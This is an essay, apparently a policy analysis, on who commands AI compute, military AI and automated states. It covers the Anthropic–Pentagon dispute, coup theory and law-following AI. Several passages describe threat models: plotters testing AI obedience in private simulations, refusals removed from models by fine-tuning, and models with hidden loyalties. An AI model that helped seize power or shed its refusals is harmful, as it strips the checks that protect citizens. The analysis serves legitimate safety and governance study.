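| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
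| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, at most about 41% of the world total. Companies use much of the rest to run cloud services for other customers or to choose the posts and advertisements people see online. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers may use a much larger share within a few years.

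A developer that rents its chips depends on the companies that own them. Anthropic now also rents from SpaceX, and two of its suppliers, Google and SpaceX, sell competing models. If its suppliers ended their contracts, Anthropic would still have its models but few chips to run them on.

The host is whoever houses the chips, and the government of that territory can send officials into the building no matter who owns the chips. Epoch AI's ownership data do not include location. In 2025, the organization estimated that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters known to Epoch AI and China about 15%, but those clusters held only a minority of the world's chips. The five American companies own 71% of the computing power in the ownership data, and Chinese companies share the other 29% with all other owners. The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled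 chips.

A government can host a system without controlling all of it. In November 2026 Poland agreed to pay about $300 million over five years for Maven, battlefield software from the American company Palantir that helps identify targets. Poland's defence minister said the country would keep the servers and data and "hold all the tools and all the keys in our hands", according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. The newsletter points out that Palantir still writes the software, and that nobody has said what Poland could do if it wanted to leave the deal in the third year.

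### Drones that carry their own computers

Drones like Russia's V2U carry their own computers, so nobody can ground them by closing a cloud account. Equipping an army's drones this way takes little computing power. A computer of the kind Nvidia sells for small robots performs roughly a fortieth as many operations per second as an H100. A million drones with one each would carry the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s, or about 1.4% of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. A state that could not afford to train a leading model could still put AI in every drone it makes.

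Engineers train a drone's small model on larger computers and must retrain it when the enemy changes its camouflage. Most armies could do this, because a model that recognises vehicles may need only a few chips for some hours or days. Large data centres might be a much greater advantage in designing new weapons. A laboratory with a million chips could simulate thousands of airframes and tactics overnight, while one with a hundred tested a handful. But the larger laboratory would gain only if its simulations resembled the battlefield and a factory could build the best design before the enemy adapted.

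A data centre might also have an advantage in coordinating thousands of drones, but only while the drones can communicate with it, so the owner of the communications network has power too. Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had refused an emergency request to activate Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, as far as Sevastopol in Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet.

Ukraine had no comparable alternative to Starlink, which gave Musk much of his power. In June 2023 the Pentagon contracted with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, so the service no longer depended only on donations and commercial subscriptions. SpaceX has since acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, and now owns the satellites and a large stock of AI chips.

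### A four-month lead over open-weight models

An army that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer does. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months.

How much a four-month lead matters depends on how fast the leading models improve. If the length of task they can handle doubles every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reported, a model four months behind could handle tasks a little less than half as long. The best models would manage a week's work, and the open ones about two days' work. This comparison is rough because Epoch AI and METR measure different things, but it suggests that a four-month lead is useful but not decisive. That could change if AI began to improve itself much faster.

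An army would still need chips to run a large open-weight model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at least seven are needed just to hold the model. A server with eight H100s draws about ten kilowatts, which a generator on a truck can supply. A brigade could therefore run its own planning assistant without depending on a cloud company.

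OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 equaled more than 200,000 of those servers. Open-weight models therefore give poorer states similar abilities, but not the capacity to do as much work. The shortfall matters little for a task that one agent can do well, such as drafting an order, but far more for searching millions of intercepted messages or testing every possible weakness in a rival's computer networks.

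The supply of open-weight models also depends on companies choosing to publish them, and many of the strongest come from China. Those companies could stop if their government asked or if selling access paid better. Existing copies would remain in use, but the gap between open and closed models would widen with each new closed model.

### Motors, batteries, magnets and gears

Besides chips, drones and robots need parts that make them move, such as motors, batteries and gears. The lightest powerful motors use magnets made with rare-earth metals. China makes about nine-tenths of these magnets and more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. Japanese companies long dominated the market for the precision gears in robot joints, but Chinese competitors have been expanding.

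China has already used this position. In October 2024 it sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which lost its main battery supplier and had to ration customers to one battery per drone. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it ran short of magnets, and Musk said the rules were affecting production of Tesla's humanoid robots.

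A country could escape this dependence more easily for small drones than for robots. If each of a drone's four motors contains 10 grams of magnets, ten million drones would need 400 tonnes, a small part of the more than 10,000 tonnes that factories outside China make each year. If a humanoid robot needed 3 kilograms, the 10 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière think plausible by the end of 2030 would need 30,000 tonnes. So an army that paid enough could probably get magnets for its drones outside China, but a company that wanted to automate a whole economy would have to buy from China or wait for new mines and factories.

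Part makers do not command weapons either. A Chinese motor company needs its government's permission to export, just as an American chip company does. Dependence on parts therefore gives more power to governments than to private owners, at least while neither side can make everything itself.

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers. One of these, the H20, performs about 15% as many operations per second as an H100, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models.

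In 2025 the United States and China bargained with chips and magnets. Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, then agreed in July to allow them again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a trade deal that included magnets. China announced much wider controls on rare earths in October but suspended them for a year after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce.

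The US Commerce Department loosened its rules further in January 2026, when it began to consider applications to sell China chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100 in operations per second and has more memory. Sellers had to submit the chips to independent testing in the United States and could send China no more than half as many as they sold to American customers. Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips remained off limits. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying even the chips that Washington allowed, partly to protect China's own chip makers.

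The controls show that a chip company cannot sell its products wherever it likes. They are less effective at stopping a rival from using chips, because smugglers can smuggle chips and Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, as Epoch AI notes. Chinese developers have also stayed only months behind with far fewer chips. The controls probably limit the number of agents China can run more than they limit those agents' capabilities.

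The US government has also begun to control who may use a model. Anthropic blocked access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under government orders, according to related headlines in TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. Fable 5 later became available again after what the company called a misunderstanding.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best recent test of who decides how an army uses AI. But Anthropic rents nearly all its chips, so the case shows more about the power of AI developers than the power of large compute owners.

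US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The two sides dispute little of the judge's account.

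In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans.

Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that the two threats conflicted, since one treated the company as dangerous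 and the other as essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. This could have been the most damaging measure, because Amazon and Google, which own most of the chips Anthropic uses, are also military contractors. If they had obeyed it literally, Anthropic would have lost most of its computing power. The government later conceded that no law allowed Hegseth's order.

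### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, in notices dated 3 March that the company received the next day. The first, section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces, covers sensitive military information systems. The second, section 4713 of the laws on public contracts, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the first designation in Lin's court in San Francisco and the second in the federal appeals court in Washington.

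The two courts disagreed from the beginning. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, but on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

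On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. She saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own software. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so even a complete victory would not have forced it to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

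On 25 September the appeals court upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report in Defense News. Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering secret attacks, not a supplier that argues openly about its contract. Section 4713 applies to "any person" who might manipulate a product in a way that disrupts its use. The majority took "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling how a product works, whatever the motive. RedState reports that Katsas considered manipulation certain because Anthropic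 deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, though he did not doubt the company's "noble intentions". Henderson thought that "manipulate", in context, meant deceptive or subversive interference.

The wording does not explain everything, because the courts also disagreed about why Hegseth had acted, though they looked at largely the same events. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its opinions, while the majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had acted because the company would not accept the contract term.

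Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the full court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Until the court rehears the case, the September ruling stands and the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its supply chain.

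### What each side feared

The Pentagon mainly argued that an army cannot plan around a tool that may refuse to work. Katsas called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that AI with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation, which RedState identifies as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

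Democratic accountability supports the same side, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Anyone who worries that a company might use AI to seize power should also hesitate to let a company decide which military operations may go ahead. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may decline the government's business but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

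Anthropic replied that it had never tried to approve individual operations and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Katsas also acknowledged the company's fear that unrestricted AI might invent targets. Anthropic can also argue that permission for "all lawful uses" would cover whatever the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons later allowed, because the Pentagon writes those rules itself and Congress has set few limits on them.

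The technical facts weaken both sides' strongest claims. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a Claude model that runs on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The company therefore could not have stopped an operation halfway through or enforced its two limits, which existed only in the contract. Its remaining influence came from training, because a model that has learned to refuse a task may still refuse it after its developer has lost access.

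### What rival companies accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" by late February. Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement that also allowed all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and would run its models only in the cloud with its own safeguards.

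OpenAI's published terms barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The limit could shrink if the Pentagon changed its policy. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff. OpenAI could answer that a company has more influence if it stays involved than if it leaves. Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with their industry's direction and filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic.

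The Pentagon could punish Anthropic partly because it had these alternatives, but replacing Claude still took time. The military used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. On 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Other agencies soon began using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding software flaws.

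On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war activities. He also said that Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development. That claim conflicts with RedState's account of the appeals opinion and with Lin's finding that the company had kept only two restrictions.

Anthropic estimates that the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic kept its limits but could not get the Pentagon to accept them.

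### Owners who work with the government

An owner who helps write a government's policy may have more power than one who resists it. Musk and Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, are helping lead Project Meridian, the Pentagon's study of future warfare. Three watchdog groups have sued, arguing that the project breaks a law requiring advisory committees to be open and balanced. Judge Amy Berman Jackson called the committee's work "entirely opaque and closed to the public" in an order of 23 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She told the Pentagon to preserve its records but has not decided whether the project is legal.

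Money can also tie owners and governments together. Banner and Backbone cites a November ProPublica report that the Pentagon was considering a loan of up to $15 billion to Hadrian Automation. The loan would pay for a dozen automated factories to make munitions, drones and other equipment. A venture firm linked to Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, has invested in Hadrian. The loan would give the Pentagon a strong claim on the factories' output but also a strong reason to keep Hadrian in business, and it might become clear which of them was in charge only if they disagreed.

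### What would show who commands

Anthropic's court case concerns whom the Pentagon may exclude, so a victory for the company would leave open whether the government can compel a company to comply. A better test would be a company refusing a demand when the government had no good substitute. If the government kept buying and the company's limits were still in place a year later, the owner would have commanded at least that use of its AI. If the president used the Defense Production Act to make the company train a model without the limits, and the courts allowed it, the government would be in command.

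Governments could also practise working without their suppliers. Poland, for example, could run Maven for three months with no updates, engineers or advice from Palantir, and record what stopped working. If its officers could still find targets and correct faults, Poland would control the system, as its minister promised. If the system became unreliable within weeks, Poland would depend on Palantir even though the servers were on Polish soil.

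Who commands a factory depends on who decides what it makes when its owner and the government disagree. Useful evidence would include how often owners turned down military orders for better-paid civilian ones, and what happened to those owners afterwards. It would also include whether a plant could keep running if China stopped sending parts, because if it could not, neither its owner nor its government would fully command it.

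Owning compute would bring far more power if the same company also owned the communications network and the factories, and had a secure supply of parts. SpaceX already has the chips and the network. Such a company would be much harder to replace than Anthropic was, but its buildings would still be on some government's territory. Whether that government could take them would depend on whether its police and soldiers were willing to go in.

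## Do rulers still depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse?

Police and soldiers usually obey their government, so most would probably enter a data centre if ordered to. They are more likely to hesitate over an order to storm a parliament or arrest the opposition. The coup scenarios assume that this hesitation protects people and that AI could remove it.

### Why soldiers join a coup or resist it

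The political scientist Naunihal Singh assembled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 for his 2014 book *Seizing Power*. About half of them, 238, succeeded. He also used hundreds of hours of interviews to reconstruct seven attempts in Ghana.

Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, which Good Authority explains as a situation in which everyone has a reason to do what everyone else is doing. An officer who hears shooting near the palace does not know who is winning. He could be executed for joining the losing side, and a hard fight could start a civil war, so he and the other officers each try to guess what the rest will do. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. Plotters therefore rush to the radio station to announce that they have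 already won, because officers who believe it will join them and make it true.

A simple calculation, which is not Singh's own, shows why opinions may matter so little. Let *p* be the chance an officer gives the coup of succeeding, *S* the difference to him between ending up on the winning and the losing side, and *d* his dislike of the plotters. He does better by joining them if:

*p* > 1/2 + *d* / (2*S*)

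If *S* is 10 and *d* is 2, he joins once he thinks the coup has more than a 60% chance of succeeding. If he risks only his next promotion, so *S* is 2, he never joins.

Senior officers find it easier to make a coup look unstoppable. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, compiled a separate list of 477 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. Officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 29% for officers outside it. This fits Singh's theory but does not prove it. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, points out that higher-ranking officers may simply command more weapons, and that Singh's statistical support rests on only two factors, the plotters' rank and the outcomes of earlier coups.

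### Moscow in August 1991

In August 1991, a group that included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who held out in the parliament building. Yeltsin's supporters spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. A few tank crews did change sides, and officers in the KGB's Alpha unit balked at storming the building. Orbach writes that the plotters cancelled the attack because they were almost certain their troops would not obey. The coup collapsed soon after.

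The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* finds this case compelling because the coup failed even though top commanders supported it. But other cases fit Singh's theory less well. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a major television station, yet President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. In Japan in 1936, some generals were leaning towards supporting rebel officers until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. The review concludes that ideology and civilians matter more than Singh allows.

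These studies also count only attempts. A general who expects his soldiers to refuse will usually not try, so the data leave out many cases in which the possibility of refusal protected a government.

If Singh is even partly right, soldiers are a less principled safeguard than the coup scenarios suggest, since many will help a usurper they dislike if they expect him to win. Governments are protected by the usurper's uncertainty about what soldiers will do. A colonel can't ask his battalion whether it would storm parliament without revealing his plan, but he could test an AI system's response to that order many times in a private simulation. If every robot ran the same model, he would then know fairly well what all of them would do.

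A small automated force might therefore matter more than its size suggests. If soldiers knew that a plotter's 500 armed robots would certainly obey him, they might join him because they expected him to win. They might instead stay out of the plot if everyone knew from public tests that the robots would refuse his orders.

Automation could also make dictatorships last longer. Albrecht and colleagues found that coup attempts by officers outside the elite roughly doubled the likelihood that a dictatorship would become a democracy over the next couple of years, while attempts by elite officers had no significant effect. Officers outside the elite made 36 of the 54 attempts since 2000. Most are junior and middle-ranking commanders, the officers an automated army would need least.

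### Mass armies, votes and taxes

Rulers once needed millions of soldiers. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) studies thirteen great powers at war between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army that stayed in one place soon used up the food nearby. After 1859, when an army first made major use of railways in war, the great powers' armed forces were on average about two million larger. The share of the population under arms rose by 2.1 percentage points, from an eighteenth-century average of 1.6%. After 1970, when guided missiles let armies strike accurately from a distance, the share fell to roughly its pre-railway level.

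There is fairly good evidence that railways helped countries mobilise more people. Countries with more track mobilised more, and Onorato and colleagues cite research showing that governments rarely laid extra track because they expected a war. Onorato and colleagues are more cautious about missiles, partly because great powers have fought few wars since 1970.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, studied countries around the world since the Napoleonic Wars and found that conscription also made a country more likely to extend the vote to more men. Many people believe that mass armies won ordinary men the vote because a state could hardly force a man to die for it and deny him a say, but Ingesson and colleagues call the relationship more complicated. Prussia, for example, made conscription universal in 1813, but until 1918 it weighted votes in its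 own elections by how much tax people paid.

Aidt and Jensen (2014) found stronger evidence for a different cause, the threat of revolution, in Europe between 1820 and 1938. Governments extended the vote when revolutions in neighbouring countries made one at home seem more likely, though wars had some effect too. Automated police could weaken this threat as well, because a crowd is less dangerous to a ruler whose guards will not join it.

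The evidence that mass armies raised taxes on the rich is stronger. Scheve and Stasavage's *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) argues that mobilising millions of men led to demands that the wealthy pay more so that the burden of war was shared fairly. David Lloyd George, Britain's chancellor, said in 1914 that while millions risked their lives, those who could not volunteer would not grudge a fair share of their possessions. In the advanced economies that mobilised for the First World War, the top rate of income tax rose from 4% in 1913 to 63%, according to New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*.

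In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) tested the idea on two centuries of inheritance taxes. They compared how these taxes changed in countries that mobilised for war and in countries that did not, which removes the effect of any fixed differences between the two groups. They found very strong evidence that mobilisation raised inheritance taxes and little evidence that extending the vote did. The method can't fully separate the effect of conscription from the effects of other things the wars brought, such as huge debts and the fear of revolution after 1917.

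People will not necessarily lose the vote when armies stop needing them. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and many other democracies have since done the same, without taking away anyone's vote. But those governments still needed people as taxpayers, officials and police, and no country has yet stopped needing people in all these roles at once.

### GenAI.mil and military staff work

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly three million staff access to commercial AI models. It passed a million users within two months, and MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon then arranged to add OpenAI's ChatGPT. The site's Agent Designer tool uses Google's Gemini and lets people without coding skills build agents for multi-step tasks, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Designer’ Tool on GenAI.mil Platform to Expand AI Access* (2026).

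By June 2026, more than 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, according to the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2026). People use the site for tasks such as searching the department's huge collection of policy documents.

These figures measure how many people have tried the tools, not how much work the agents do. When the site reached a million users, they had entered nearly 40 million prompts, or about 40 each, roughly one per working day over two months. An agent in this count may be just a saved set of instructions for summarising reports.

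Still, officials see the agents as a way to manage with fewer people. The Pentagon lost staff through a deferred resignation programme, which paid civilian employees for some months if they agreed to leave. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes an official, Glassman, who said the department had "lost some really, really good people" and that the pressure on staffing would continue. He then described GenAI.mil, with 100,000 agents already made, as a foundation the department could build on.

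The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, is also developing an Agent Network with Indo-Pacific Command, which directs US forces from India to the American west coast. CDAO plans to deploy the first targeting agents within a year. The Pentagon says people will continue to make critical operational decisions, but no public evaluation yet shows how often officers reject the agents' recommendations.

### Tax offices, benefits and police

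Civilian agencies mostly use AI to sort cases, find documents and draft text. The National Taxpayer Advocate, the internal watchdog of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reported that the agency lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025. Later that year, the IRS began introducing AI agents from the software company Salesforce in its legal and appeals offices. Salesforce said the agents could not make final decisions or pay out money.

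Auditors have found that agencies sometimes adopt AI faster than they learn to supervise it. Australia's National Audit Office reported in February 2025 that the country's tax office was using 43 AI models and had not completed ethics assessments for 74% of them. Office assistants have also sold better than they have performed in evaluations. Britain's Department for Business and Trade tested Microsoft's Copilot for three months and reported in 2025 that staff saved time on some writing tasks, but it found no robust evidence of higher productivity.

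Britain's welfare department uses a machine-learning model to flag suspicious applications for advance payments, and an official then decides whether to pay. The department's own assessment, released in late 2024, found that the model flagged people unevenly by age, disability and nationality. London's Metropolitan Police reported in 2025 that its live facial-recognition cameras had scanned more than three million faces in a year, leading to 962 arrests and ten false alerts. An officer decides whether to stop anyone the system recognises.

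The law still requires a person to take part in some decisions. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, although it allows exceptions. Germany uses such an exception for simple tax returns. Since 2017 its tax offices have been able to send out assessments that no official has looked at, unless the return needs individual attention. Officials still handle contested cases, seizures of property and most questions of judgement.

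These systems do far less than the agents in the coup scenarios. Governments have used them to automate the routine parts of a decision first and kept an official at the final step.

### Better services and fewer people to object

A tax agent that compares millions of records could find pensioners who have never claimed money they are owed. It could also search every opposition donor's records for minor mistakes. Switching it from one task to the other would take only a line of instructions, which very few people might see.

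A politically motivated investigation needs more people to cooperate when human officials carry it out than when AI agents do. In September 1972 President Nixon's aide John Dean gave the head of the IRS, Johnnie Walters, a list of about 200 political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in his safe. A president who could directly instruct an AI agent to conduct audits would not have needed Walters's cooperation.

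Officials can't always stop an abuse. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's benefits agency used a scheme called Robodebt, which estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their yearly income. The agency then demanded repayment from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. Some staff warned their managers, who carried on, and a royal commission later found the scheme unlawful. The calculation was too simple to count as AI, but it removed much of the checking officials once did before sending a demand, so fewer of them had a chance to stop a wrong one.

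A government could automate the search for errors without automating the decision to punish. For example, it could let agents award benefits on their own but require two officials to approve any investigation, and keep a record that courts and opposition politicians could inspect. This would give up some of the savings but preserve the jobs in which a refusal matters most.

### People an automated force would still need

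A ruler with a robot army would still depend on the people who repair, supply and program it. In 2011 the US Air Force needed about 170 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock. If those people stopped work, the patrols would soon end.

But a coup can be over before a strike has much effect. The plotters in Moscow gave up after three days, and robots that were already charged and armed could seize a capital in hours. Mechanics would also face the uncertainty that Singh's officers did, and few would want to be the first to stop work while armed machines guarded the workshop.

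Civilians who refuse to cooperate have more effect when the usurper still has to govern. In March 1920, soldiers seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor. The army's leaders would not fire on the rebels, but workers went on strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused him money. He gave up after four days. Orbach criticises Singh for leaving out this coup and others from before 1950. A usurper whose AI agents could run the ministries and process payments would be harder to remove this way, though he would still need power stations, ports and food supplies.

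The number of people also matters because any one of them might give the plot away. If each person needed had a 5% chance of warning someone, independently of the others, the chance that nobody did would be about 54% with twelve people (0.95¹²) and practically zero with 600. Real people influence one another, so the true chances would differ, but a plot that needs a dozen engineers is much easier to keep secret than one that needs a battalion.

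### AI that obeys the law

AI agents could also refuse some orders. In a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review*, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed law-following AI, meaning agents that developers train to refuse users' orders to act illegally. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for whoever they served. Under their proposal, the law would place duties on agents without giving them rights. They think governments should be especially reluctant to use agents that have not met the law-following standard.

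Under this proposal, an agent ordered to delete opposition voters from the electoral register would check the order against the law and decline. It would not have to judge whether the policy was wise. The proposal is therefore narrower than asking AI to do what is morally right, and easier to defend in a democracy.

It is harder to say who would decide what the law means. Courts may take months to rule, while an agent has to act within seconds. It could predict the ruling, or stop and ask a lawyer when unsure. But if the government's own lawyers supplied the answer, an agent meant to follow the law could end up simply obeying the government. In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal employees to follow his and the attorney general's interpretation of the law in their official work. An agent under the same rule would refuse only what the president already considered illegal. Independent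 courts would need some way to correct the agent's instructions, and someone would have to install the corrections.

Armed forces object that a weapon must not refuse a valid order. A drone that wrongly hesitated could get soldiers killed, and an enemy might learn to trigger refusals, perhaps by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. Even if the software wrongly refused only one lawful order in a thousand, a force that gave 100,000 such orders in a campaign would have 100 of them refused.

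Under military law, American soldiers must generally presume that an order is lawful unless it is obviously illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Developers could apply the same standard to AI agents. They could also limit refusal to the uses that matter most in a coup, so that armed robots would refuse to attack people inside their own country unless several separate authorities had approved it. This rule would seldom interfere in a foreign war. It would be harder to apply during an invasion or an armed uprising, and a usurper would probably claim that one was happening.

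A military model's refusals are not a reliable safeguard if one person can change the model. Researchers have repeatedly removed refusals from open-weight models with a little extra training, and anyone with full access to a military model could probably do the same.

### Safeguards and who has adopted them

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers and governments divide control over powerful AI, check it for hidden loyalties, and write down what it must refuse to do. Governments and companies have adopted parts of this advice, though usually for reasons other than preventing coups.

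| Safeguard | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models refuse to help a coup | Anthropic's published rules forbid it; OpenAI's rules are less specific |
| Independent experts check models for secret loyalties | Developers run some tests for hidden goals, but outsiders do not inspect all the training data and code |
| Armed forces buy AI from several suppliers | The Pentagon does this |
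| No one person can direct enough military AI for a coup | No government has announced such a limit |
| Several groups have access to the most capable models | Companies decide this case by case |

Anthropic comes closest to the first recommendation. In the constitution it published in January 2026, it tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a seizure of power has always needed, and to refuse to help with one, even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers only the company's general-access models, and people can sometimes trick a model into breaking its rules. OpenAI's published rules don't name coups, but they forbid uses such as mass surveillance and persecution, which would exclude many of the methods in the coup scenarios.

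Having several suppliers makes it harder for one company to control an army secretly. It does less to restrain a president, who can drop a supplier that refuses, as the Pentagon dropped Anthropic. Of the recommendations, the limit on how many weapons one person can direct would restrain a president most. It is also the one commanders have the strongest military reasons to resist, because a single chain of command is faster.

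A related California law, in force since January 2026, protects employees of large AI developers who report certain serious dangers. These employees might be the first to notice a hidden loyalty, at least while developers still employ enough of them.

### Signs that rulers need fewer people

The most useful measure would be the number of people who must cooperate before a government can use force at home. An inspector could take a realistic order, such as clearing a square in the capital, and list everyone whose cooperation it requires, from the person who gives it to the person who loads the vehicles. If the list shrank from several hundred people to twenty, rulers would depend much less on their soldiers, even if the army employed as many people as before. Automating the units that guard the capital and its leaders would matter more than automating units at a distant front.

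In civilian offices, auditors could measure how often officials reject an AI's recommendations. A low rate might mean that the AI is good or that officials have stopped checking, so auditors should insert unlawful recommendations as tests and count how many the officials reject. They should also find out what happens when officials refuse. If managers pass the case to an agent that approves it, the officials no longer limit anyone's power.

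Strikes would provide the clearest evidence, because they show what happens when people withhold their work. If tax staff stopped work for three months and revenue hardly fell, the government would learn that it could manage without them. An army would learn the same about its mechanics if its drones kept flying through a long strike. But if a government had to raise strikers' pay to get them back, that would show it still needed them.

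## Would people whose work is not needed be shut out of the economy?

Workers would lose their bargaining power if employers could do without them, because a strike would win nothing. They wouldn't necessarily be poor, since they might own shares or receive a public income. People arguing about AI and jobs often confuse a fall in the labour share, which is workers' part of national income, with falling wages and economic exclusion. The labour share can fall while wages rise, and people with enough other income wouldn't be excluded even if their wages fell almost to nothing.

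### A smaller share of a much larger income

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily machines can replace workers. An elasticity of 2 means that if machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers, employers use about 2% more machines per worker. As machines accumulate, their owners' share of income grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Suppose the elasticity is 2 and workers start with 60% of national income. If the number of workers stays the same, and *k* is the stock of machines and other capital as a multiple of the starting stock, output is:

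*Y* = (0.4√*k* + 0.6)²

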